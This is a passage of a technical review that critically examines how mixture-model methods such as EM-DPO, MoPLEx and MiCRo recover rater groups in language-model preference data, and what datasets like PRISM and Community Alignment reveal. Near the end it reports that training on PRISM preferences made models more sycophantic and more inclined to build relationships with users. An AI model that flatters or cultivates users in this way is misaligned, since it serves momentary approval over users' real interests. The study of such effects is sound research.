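Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated raters from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). The simulation used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of how people in different countries answered poll questions. For each question, a simulated rater drew a preferred answer from their country's distribution and rejected one of the other options at random. For example, a simulated Mexican rater had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army to fight drug traffickers and a 13% chance of opposing it, and otherwise gave no view.

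Each of the 1,500 training raters answered 32 questions. The data given to EM-DPO showed which answers came from the same rater, but not the rater's country. The test questions were new wordings of the training questions. The table shows the percentage of test choices each method predicted correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
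| One DPO model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
| k-means, then DPO | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 |
| DPO with true country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

EM-DPO beat the single model for Britain and Pakistan but not for Indonesia or Mexico. Even training on the true labels raised the average by only one point, so this test could hardly have shown a large benefit from finding the groups. EM-DPO was barely better than k-means, although it had four components and k-means had two clusters.

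These scores don't show whether EM-DPO put raters in the right groups. For each country, the researchers reported results from the component with the largest reward margin on that country's evaluation data. If a mixture had sorted raters at random, every component would have learned the same pooled preferences, and the best match would score about the same as the single model, which got 73.0%, half a point below EM-DPO. A direct test would compare each rater's most probable component with their country, but the paper doesn't report one.

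In all four countries, EM-DPO's margins were larger than those of the models trained on true labels (1.617 against 1.183 for Pakistan, for instance). Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the labelled groups, but the simulation has no such structure, because all raters from a country draw their answers from the same distribution. Margins can also grow because a model trains for longer, and EM-DPO trained for five rounds.

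The researchers also combined the components into one language model designed to limit the largest regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. The largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the single DPO model and 3.54 for picking a component at random for each response. However, they calculated regret from the fitted components' rewards, so a low figure means that the combined model balances the components. This helps the four countries only if the components represent them.

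### Two personalities that are exact opposites

The other EM-DPO test used artificial personalities and the MPI dataset, which contains 990 short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The first personality's weights on these traits, in order, are (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5). The second has the same weights with the signs reversed, and the third has (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Each simulated rater made only one choice, from either two or three phrases, so there were no repeated choices to link to the same rater.

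Because opposed raters cancel out in anonymous pairwise data, the pairwise choices look exactly as they would if 60% of raters clicked at random and the rest had the third personality. Accuracy on the test choices follows this pattern:

| Method | First | Its opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| k-means, pairs | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
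| k-means, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The single model learned something about the third personality but almost nothing about the two opposed ones. Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy for both opposed personalities and lowered it slightly for the third. For the opposed pair, EM-DPO closed about a third of the gap between random guessing and training on the true labels. The gain for the opposed pair agrees with the theory that choices among three responses can reveal opposed groups, although a three-way choice also contains more information because the rater rejects two responses instead of one.

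Part of the 58.4% may come from the scoring method. A component that predicts the first personality's choices 47% of the time predicts the opposite personality's choices 53% of the time. Four components that matched the first personality 47%, 49%, 51% and 53% of the time would therefore score 53% for both personalities, even if they differed only by chance.

K-means can create such differences because it groups raters by the text they chose. If one cluster contains everyone who picked an outgoing phrase, a model trained on that cluster will favour outgoing phrases even if all those raters clicked at random. EM-DPO starts from k-means clusters, so it could keep this split. Repeating the test with random clickers in place of the opposed personalities would show how much accuracy the clustering produces on its own.

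Margins can also mislead in the personality data. For the third personality, EM-DPO with three-way choices had a larger margin than the model trained on true labels (0.729 against 0.696), but its accuracy was nearly eight points lower. The regret figures have another problem here, because the researchers fitted four components and reported four regrets for three personalities. The largest regret was 3.44 for the combined model and 4.14 for the single model.

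### Sorting rankings by criterion or profile

Li and colleagues measured group assignment directly. Their first dataset came from UltraFeedback, where the known groups were four criteria for ranking responses: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They kept only cases in which the rankings differed by criterion, which left 3,612 rankings for training and 452 for testing. Their second dataset, from PERSONA, contained pairwise choices by twelve simulated profiles that differed in age, sex and race. It had 1,905 choices for training and 258 for testing.

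Every method assigned each ranking to its most probable component. The researchers then matched components to the known groups in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

| Method | UltraFeedback | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Guessing among equal groups would be right 25% of the time on UltraFeedback and about 8% on PERSONA. But choosing the best match between components and groups afterwards raises chance accuracy, especially with many groups and few test cases. I roughly estimate it at 29% for UltraFeedback and 18% for PERSONA, if the researchers matched components on the test data and the methods used all components equally. So the three pairwise mixtures, including MaxMin-RLHF, show little or no sign of recovering either set of groups.

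EM-DPO needs several choices from each rater, which the comparison may not have provided. Li and colleagues don't describe how they ran the other methods, and their data contain prompts, responses and rankings but no rater identifiers. If they treated each ranking as coming from a separate rater, EM-DPO had only one answer per person, and so did MaxMin-RLHF, which also assigns raters to groups. The results would then be little evidence of how these two methods perform when choices are linked by rater. MiCRo doesn't use rater identifiers, so this wouldn't affect it.

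MoPLEx's 57% on PERSONA is surprisingly high, because a single pairwise choice gives limited information about who made it. Suppose twelve equally sized groups judge the same kinds of responses to the same kinds of prompts. A choice has two possible outcomes, and a sorting rule can assign each outcome to only one group. The rule can therefore be right at most 2/12 of the time, or 17%, even if it is based on the groups' exact preferences.

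A method can therefore score 57% only by using differences between the prompts or responses shown to each profile. MoPLEx could do this through its generated responses, because its formula gives a comparison a higher probability when both original responses score well above the generated ones, whichever original response the rater preferred. A component that learned to give high scores to one profile's texts could then be assigned that profile's comparisons without learning what the profile prefers.

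Accuracy at predicting the PERSONA choices rose from 65.1% to 76.4% when Li and colleagues increased the total number of responses from 20 to 26. Their identifiability bound stops ruling out twelve groups at 24 responses, so the rise seems to support their theory. But the added responses can't provide the missing evidence about groups, because nobody ranked them. Accuracy could equally have risen because more generated responses make each profile's texts easier to recognise.

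The percentages for individual profiles also suggest that the methods were not all evaluated on the same data. For the first profile, the pairwise mixtures' scores are all multiples of 1/17, while MoPLEx's are multiples of 1/18. Over the twelve profiles, the denominators that fit the pairwise mixtures' scores add up to 237, the size of the validation set. EM-DPO's twelve scores average about 23%, but its reported overall accuracy is 18.3%.

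### How much longer rankings help

Li and colleagues also tested MoPLEx with parts removed. This table gives each version's accuracy at ordering pairs of responses on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| With pairs instead of full rankings | 71.6% |
| Without generated responses | 70.7% |
| With one component | 65.5% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.6% |
| EM-DPO | 59.3% |
| One DPO model | 58.2% |
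| MiCRo | 57.7% |

MoPLEx was 11 points ahead of MaxMin-RLHF even with pairs, so most of its lead must come from something other than full rankings. The 9.5-point gain over one component is also hard to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the mixture uses a test ranking to choose a component and then uses that component to predict the same ranking. On pairwise data, two components that disagreed about every pair would score 100% this way, because one of them would always match the observed choice.

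A mixture can be useful without assigning groups perfectly, so Li and colleagues also compared the trained models' responses. A reward model trained on the true rankings for each criterion judged these responses against the top-ranked ones in the dataset. MoPLEx won 58% of the time, 4.3 points more than the pairwise mixtures and 7 points more than the single models. These gaps are much smaller than the gap in group assignment.

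One synthetic test avoids the complications of real text by using lists of integers, such as [2, 3, 1], as responses. The first group ranks responses by the first integer, the second group by the second, and so on, without errors. When there were three or four groups and each ranking compared only two responses, a small language model trained by EM assigned choices to groups no better than chance, even with 100,000 training examples. Accuracy rose when rankings included more responses.

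But sorting single choices is hard even for someone who knows the groups' rules exactly, because the groups often agree. If the integers are independent and there are no ties, the best possible accuracy is as follows:

| Responses ranked | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 47% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% | 78% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The fitted models failed with pairs, scoring near 33% for three groups and 25% for four. But part of the improvement with longer rankings would appear even if the model were given the true groups. Comparing the fitted rewards with the true rules would separate the two effects.

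### Components that specialise in different criteria

Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo on response pairs from HelpSteer2 and RPR, leaving out pairs for which every criterion gave the same preference. HelpSteer2 rates responses on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and RPR uses nine, including scientific rigour and humour. The training data didn't record which criterion each choice came from.

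Shen and colleagues then tested every component on every criterion and reported the best one for each, as in the EM-DPO tests. MiCRo's best components had an average accuracy of 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for the single reward model. The researchers also tested a mixture with fixed weights, as in MaxMin-RLHF. Its best components scored about 87% and 80%, so letting the weights depend on the prompt added roughly five points on RPR and one on HelpSteer2.

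The fixed mixture's strong result does not contradict MaxMin-RLHF's near-chance results in Li and colleagues' tests, because the experiments measured different things. Shen and colleagues chose the best component for each criterion after seeing the test results, while Li and colleagues tested whether the mixture could assign each ranking on its own. Shen and colleagues also built their components on a reward model already trained on other preference data.

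On RPR, the single model scored 88% on humour and 84% on storytelling, but only 42% on factual accuracy and 33% on scientific rigour. Trained on contradictory labels, it followed some criteria and often did the opposite of what others required. A mixture avoided this because its components could learn different criteria.

The researchers trained MiCRo's second stage, which uses context, on 50 labelled examples per criterion and no longer used the test results to choose the best component. Accuracy then fell to 82.2% on RPR and 78.3% on HelpSteer2, still above the single model. The RPR comparison with the fixed mixture is uncertain because its nine scores are identical in two experiments with different training data. One set may be a copying error.

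Most of this advantage disappeared when Shen and colleagues trained the models on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary preference pairs, instead of the deliberately contradictory data. The single model scored 80.0% on RPR, and MiCRo scored 81.1%.

### A recovery test for mixtures fitted to language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied raters that are themselves language models. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items, two at a time, on each of four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Their mixture draws a new component for every comparison. It therefore treats the choices as anonymous, even though they all come from one language model. Component $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

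$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}),$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the item's reward and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made at random.

To check the fitting procedure, Chawla and colleagues generated data from the same model, varying the noise and the numbers of components, items and comparisons. They report accurate recovery with up to four components, across the noise levels and the correlations between components' rewards that they tested. Recovery got worse with five components, even though 50 items give 1,225 equations (one per pair probability) for the model's 254 unknowns.

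A mixture model can recover groups well in simulation and still fail when groups are exactly opposed. A single component with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the same probability for every pair as a 75/25 mixture of two exactly opposed components that never choose at random. Randomly drawn rewards are almost never exact opposites, so average recovery over many simulated datasets can look good even though recovery is impossible in this case.

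The two factual subjects provide another check, because cities ranked by population and isotopes ranked by half-life each have one correct order. Chawla and colleagues measured the effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five have equal weight. It was 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations and 4.48 for Qwen 2.5 14B on half-lives. Both estimates are close to the researchers' maximum of five components, and recovery in their simulations was less reliable near that maximum.

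Even if the components are real, they don't represent different values here. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver as the third-largest city on the list, while the largest component ranks it 41st. The researchers attribute such patterns to persistent confusion about particular items. People could make similar mistakes when they judge factual answers, and a mixture might then separate them by knowledge rather than values.

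### What simulated raters leave out

The country simulation follows the fitted model more closely than its use of real polls might suggest. Suppose a question has $n$ options and a country's people choose option $a$ with probability $p_a$. The pair $a$ and $b$ appears either because a simulated rater chose $a$ and rejected $b$, with probability $p_a/(n-1)$, or the reverse, with probability $p_b/(n-1)$. Given that the pair appears, the probability that $a$ won is

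$$\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b} = \sigma(\log p_a - \log p_b).$$

This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log p_a$. The personality simulation draws its choices from a Bradley–Terry model, and Chawla and colleagues also generated their test data from the model they fitted. These conditions favour the methods, so failure is a serious warning. Success shows that a method can recover groups of the kind it assumes, given enough data, but not that human raters form such groups.

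The country simulation also turns disagreement within a country into random error. In the Mexican example, 87% of people who took a side supported using the army. If those people had fixed views, the persistent disagreement $\tau$ on this question would be 0.46. Simulated Mexicans instead draw a new answer each time, so $\tau$ within the country is zero. The simulation also removes any correlation between one person's answers that their country doesn't explain.

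Real people's answers depend on more than nationality. On some questions, religious people in Mexico and Pakistan might agree with each other more than with less religious people in their own countries, and a mixture fitted to everyone's answers might group people by how religious they are instead of by country. The simulation can't produce this result because nationality is the only lasting difference between its raters.

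Harder tests could include populations without groups. Researchers could simulate raters whose preferences vary smoothly, or who share the same values but differ in how carefully they answer, and report how often each method finds separate groups. The tests of EM-DPO and MoPLEx always included at least two groups, so they don't measure this false-positive rate.

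## What has been found in data from human raters

Researchers don't know which groups human raters belong to, so they can't check a mixture's assignments directly, as they can in simulations. They need indirect evidence, such as whether a rater's component predicts choices that weren't used to fit the model. The amount of evidence available depends on the dataset.

### What the datasets allow

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) combines people's ratings of responses with a survey of what they want from AI, and focuses on topics where people tend to disagree. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original 1,500 raters to judge new conversations. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries pick the best of four responses.

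In MultiPref, four people judge each pair of responses. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a version of it with 990 conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a small dataset about how assistants should use what they remember about a user.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per rater | Raters per item | Repeats | Ties | Rater information |
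|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 choices (median) | 1 | Accidental | Equal ratings | Demographics, stated values |
| PRISM-X | 530, all from PRISM | About 128, of several kinds | 1 | New prompts after two years | Equal ratings | Same as PRISM |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 choices (median) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Not planned | No | Demographics, political stance |
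| MultiPref | – | – | 4 | Not planned | Yes | – |
| DICES | 160 | About 400 ratings | About 66 | Not planned | Three-way rating | Demographics |
| Memory-aware data | 87 | About 9 choices | – | 75, after three days | Yes | – |

PRISM links each choice to a rater, so researchers can test whether some of a person's choices predict the others. But each rater writes their own prompts and nobody else judges the same responses, so PRISM has no cases of two people disagreeing about the same pair. In MultiPref, more than one person judges each pair, so researchers can measure how often people disagree and about what.

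Community Alignment is better suited to finding groups because it has both rater identifiers and prompts that many people judged. Its raters choose among four responses, which can also help distinguish groups with opposed preferences from raters who click at random. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that the dataset's record of raters' political stances might help detect conflicts between them. DICES comes closest to the full table of answers that latent class analysis was designed for, but it contains safety ratings rather than choices between responses.

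*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the value of repeated observations, but only the memory-aware dataset includes planned repeats of the same pairwise question. Ten raters in that dataset preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but ten people are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Responses that hide disagreement

A dataset can't reveal a difference in values if all its responses express the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose among responses written to differ on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers were almost all secular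 and self-expressive.

Drawing several answers from the same model didn't help much. On average, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses this method to produce three of the four answers in each conversation's first turn.

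The researchers also tested how much a model could learn about values from PRISM's responses. They had GPT-4o relabel the response pairs, always choosing the response closer to a given value, and trained language models on the new labels. The trained models barely moved towards that value. Models trained on more varied responses to the same prompts beat the original models about 70–90% of the time. So even raters who consistently followed their values might leave little evidence of those values in PRISM.

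In the same survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues averaged each person's choices on each dimension, and the averages formed a single peak near the middle, not separate clusters. But each person answered only 20 questions, or about seven per dimension if the topics were evenly split. With so few answers, two equally sized groups with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 on the 0–1 scale would also produce a single peak. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against sharply divided camps than against moderately different groups.

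### Why raters disagree about the same responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as contested if raters chose opposite sides and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested.

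The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
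| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But the "errors" in the table are faults in the responses, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others. The taxonomy has no category for lapses in a rater's attention, because these wouldn't show in the text. Most pairs also differ somewhat in length or format, so it is easy to find a plausible reason for any disagreement.

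A split vote alone is weak evidence of lasting disagreement, because occasional mistakes could produce many split votes. If four raters agree on which response is better, but each independently picks the other one 10% of the time, they will split on about 34% of pairs. MultiPref defines a contested pair more strictly, so its figures aren't directly comparable to this one.

Most of the causes of disagreement in the table aren't differences in values either. When a prompt is underspecified, two raters may want the same thing but guess differently about what the user meant. Verbosity and format are mainly matters of taste. Refusals are more likely to involve values, for instance when raters disagree about whether a model should discuss physically punishing a pet. Refusals were a common cause in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2, so a mixture fitted to HelpSteer2 would probably separate raters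 more by their preferences on length and formatting than by their ethical views.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Chance is 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their reward gaps were about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's didn't help.

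The Bradley–Terry formula allows a model to predict a near-even split between two responses. The models failed at the harder task of predicting from the text which new pairs people would disagree about.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did somewhat better with models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One model learned a mean and a variance from the strength of raters' preferences and reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another model learned the distribution of HelpSteer2's 1–5 ratings and reached 0.65. Neither model uses groups or rater identifiers, so a developer can identify some pairs of responses that raters disagree on without knowing who disagrees with whom.

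The researchers used the second model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' responses. In 21 of them, the responses differed in whether they complied with the request or refused it. In all 21, the judge preferred the response that complied.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in a reward model. Three people looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response. The model's predictions differed from these estimates by an average of 16 percentage points when a prompt had a single correct answer and 26 points when it had several good answers. This is weaker evidence than a count of real choices because it relies on three people's guesses about others' preferences.

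### Looking for personal preferences in choices between responses

If raters belong to groups with different rewards, their past choices should help predict their later ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by giving rater $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_i).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response. $V$ holds a small set of reward directions shared by all raters, $\bar w$ contains the population's weights on those directions, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between rater $i$'s weights and the population's. A mixture of linear rewards is a special case of this model, so if there were large groups with different rewards, the personal terms $\delta_i$ should improve predictions.

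Personal terms for individual raters did not reliably improve predictions on Community Alignment or PRISM. For 200 raters in Community Alignment, typically with 225 pairs each, the fitted model predicted 67% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. This gain came from the shared weights, since removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal terms did not help for raters with more data either, and fitting them for new raters from just five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

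The researchers also checked whether their method could find known personal preferences. In a simulated population with strongly conflicting preferences, a rater's own reward direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another rater's did. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's responses raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so PRISM's small number of choices per rater was enough to recover a strong preference.

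Weaker or rarer preferences could still go undetected. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a group that takes the opposite side from everyone else on 5% of pairs, and all raters choose the response their group prefers 75% of the time. Knowing every rater's group would then raise average accuracy by only 0.25 points, which is about the size of the noise in these results. To find such a minority, researchers would need to analyze the contested pairs separately. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence, such as those that Raj's adjustments produced on PRISM.

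PRISM-X tested personal preferences on new judgments by people who had taken part in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues trained one language model on pooled PRISM choices and another that also learned a separate representation of each rater. In blind comparisons, the 530 raters judged these two models against a generic model and one prompted with information about the rater.

The raters preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Some tastes may have changed over the two years, and 19 choices may be too few to learn raters' tastes well. The study didn't test groups, but the small gain from personalisation is consistent with the results of Eldagla and colleagues.

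Sorensen and colleagues found clusters of PRISM raters, and the cluster descriptions contrast people who like simplicity with people who like nuanced, comprehensive answers. In the taxonomy of contested pairs, this is a difference in style. The PRISM results were also noisy because the researchers used only about 8,000 choices, and they base their main conclusions on larger datasets.

### Clusters in safety and opinion ratings

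In Sorensen and colleagues' clustering method, a language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes that person's values in a short text called a value profile. A second model predicts ratings from the profile. The algorithm starts with 100 profiles and looks for a small set that predicts ratings well when each rater is assigned to the best-fitting one. The researchers then assign new raters to profiles using some of each person's ratings and test the predictions on the rest.

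For DICES, two clusters captured 60% of the predictive information in a rater's own past ratings, and eight clusters predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person. For OpinionQA, a survey of US opinions with about 10,000 respondents, two clusters captured 51%, and eight again predicted nearly as well as individual profiles. Clusters also improved predictions of hate speech ratings from 864 people, but they captured a smaller share of the information. All these comparisons used ratings that had not been used to assign raters to clusters.

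Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and OpinionQA may fall into very few types. But the same pattern could arise if raters differed smoothly on a single trait, such as how readily they call a remark harmful. If that trait is normally distributed, splitting raters at the average and giving everyone in each half that half's mean preserves $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance. Eight well-chosen groups preserve about 97%. Sorensen and colleagues used a different measure, but it behaves similarly to variance when differences between raters are small.

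The DICES profiles fit this explanation. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". These could be two ends of one continuum, or they could reflect different interpretations of what counts as unsafe. To test for separate groups, researchers could compare the clusters with a model in which each rater has a personal threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. If the clusters predict ratings no better than the thresholds do, there is no reason to assume separate types.

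Other methods group raters directly by their answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people by how often they give the same label to the same item, so it needs raters who judged some of the same items. It also fixes the number of clusters in advance, so that number isn't evidence of how many groups exist. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) also clusters raters by their behaviour, then checks the clusters against information about the raters. Such matches should be interpreted cautiously, because testing five clusters against ten traits makes 50 comparisons, and two or three would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

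### How much demographics explain

Demographic groups can differ in their average ratings even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's ratings. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants rated comments as more offensive than participants from other racial groups did, and people over 60 gave higher offensiveness ratings than middle-aged people. Men and women didn't differ significantly. The analysis compared ratings of the same comments, so differences in what people read can't explain these results.

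These differences are compatible with the null result that Ivey and colleagues reported for offensiveness, because a real gap between group averages can be too small, relative to the variation within each group, to improve predictions noticeably.

In PRISM, Raj tested six characteristics, including age, region, education and political orientation, and found that only gender was related to raters' generosity after correction for multiple tests. Gender explained only 1.8% of the variance. If the two gender groups were the same size, their averages would differ by about 0.27 standard deviations. Generosity doesn't affect pairwise choices in any case.

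Sorensen and colleagues likewise found that demographics added little except in OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Grouping people into two clusters predicted DICES ratings better than grouping them by country. The four DICES clusters had similar demographic mixes. Four clusters predicted hate speech ratings better than religiosity did, and OpinionQA responses better than ideology did.

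Raters' stated attitudes may be more useful than their demographics. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that using demographics and survey answers improved predictions of individual offensiveness ratings by 22% over a baseline. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion of toxic content online did about as well as one given full demographic information.

### When a component counts as a value group

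A component that improves predictions may reflect raters' taste, carelessness or interpretation of the instructions, so calling it a value group requires more evidence.

A component that represents a distinct group of raters should recur when researchers fit the mixture to separate halves of the raters, or when they assign each rater to a component twice, using a different half of that rater's choices each time. A continuous trait can also pass this test. If normally distributed scores from the two halves of each rater's choices have a correlation of 0.5, dividing raters at the median puts 67% of them on the same side both times, compared with 50% by chance. Sorensen and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits of the raters, but predictions can improve by a similar amount in every split even if the clusters differ.

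Group membership should also predict what a rater chooses later. The clusters in DICES, OpinionQA and the hate speech data predicted other ratings by the same people, but those ratings came from the original data collection. A misread instruction could therefore affect both the ratings used for clustering and the ones used for testing. None of the clustering studies discussed here tested its groups on newly collected choices by the same people. With PRISM-X, researchers could now fit a mixture to the original PRISM choices and check whether membership predicts what the 530 returning raters preferred two years later.

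Differences between components should remain after controlling for response length, style and rater carelessness. A single length weight for all raters isn't enough, because opposite preferences about length would cancel out. The length weight has to vary between raters, and the researcher can then check whether the components differ in anything else. Length is less of a problem in PRISM because its creators told the models to keep responses under 50 words. But the PRISM clusters differ in how much detail and complexity raters like, so these differences might not remain after controlling for style.

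Rater carelessness needs to be controlled for separately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fitted a choice model to the opening turns of PRISM conversations and estimated a lapse rate of 0.12, meaning that about one choice in eight was unrelated to the quality of the responses. If a few raters account for most of these lapses, a mixture may give them their own component. Comparing the direction of the components' rewards would help to show whether this has happened.

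Finally, group membership should relate to values that researchers measured separately. PRISM is useful for checking this because raters described their values and how they wanted AI to behave before they saw any responses. The OpinionQA clusters have the best evidence of this kind. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm had no demographic information. But many of the survey's questions were political, so this doesn't show that a similar division would appear in choices between chatbot responses. The DICES profiles also mention values, but a language model inferred those values from the same kind of ratings that the profiles then predict, so they aren't an independent measure.

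By this standard, no group found so far in choices between language model responses has enough support to count as a value group. The evidence is better for groups found in opinion surveys, but these mostly matched a known political divide.

### Groups as a tool for prediction

A developer may not need value groups. A model that can predict a user's preference for short answers can provide them whether the preference comes from values, taste or lack of time. Sorensen and colleagues also see practical advantages in clusters, which avoid excessive personalisation and reduce the need to infer a private profile of each user. On this view, a cluster is justified if it improves predictions on held-out choices and its drawbacks are acceptable. The DICES clusters meet that standard even if they only divide a continuum.

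This is a reasonable defence, but it holds only if prediction improves. Personal terms did not reliably improve prediction on PRISM or Community Alignment, so a developer using similar data would first have to show that groups do better. A model can also predict people's choices without serving them well. Kirk and colleagues found that training on PRISM preferences made models more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. Raters rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about the long-term effects.

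The interpretation of components matters most when a developer uses them to decide whose interests count. Suppose a small component consists of raters who misread the form and marked the worse response each time. A mixture could predict their choices very well, but a training method that protects the worst-off component would then make the model's responses worse, which these raters never wanted.
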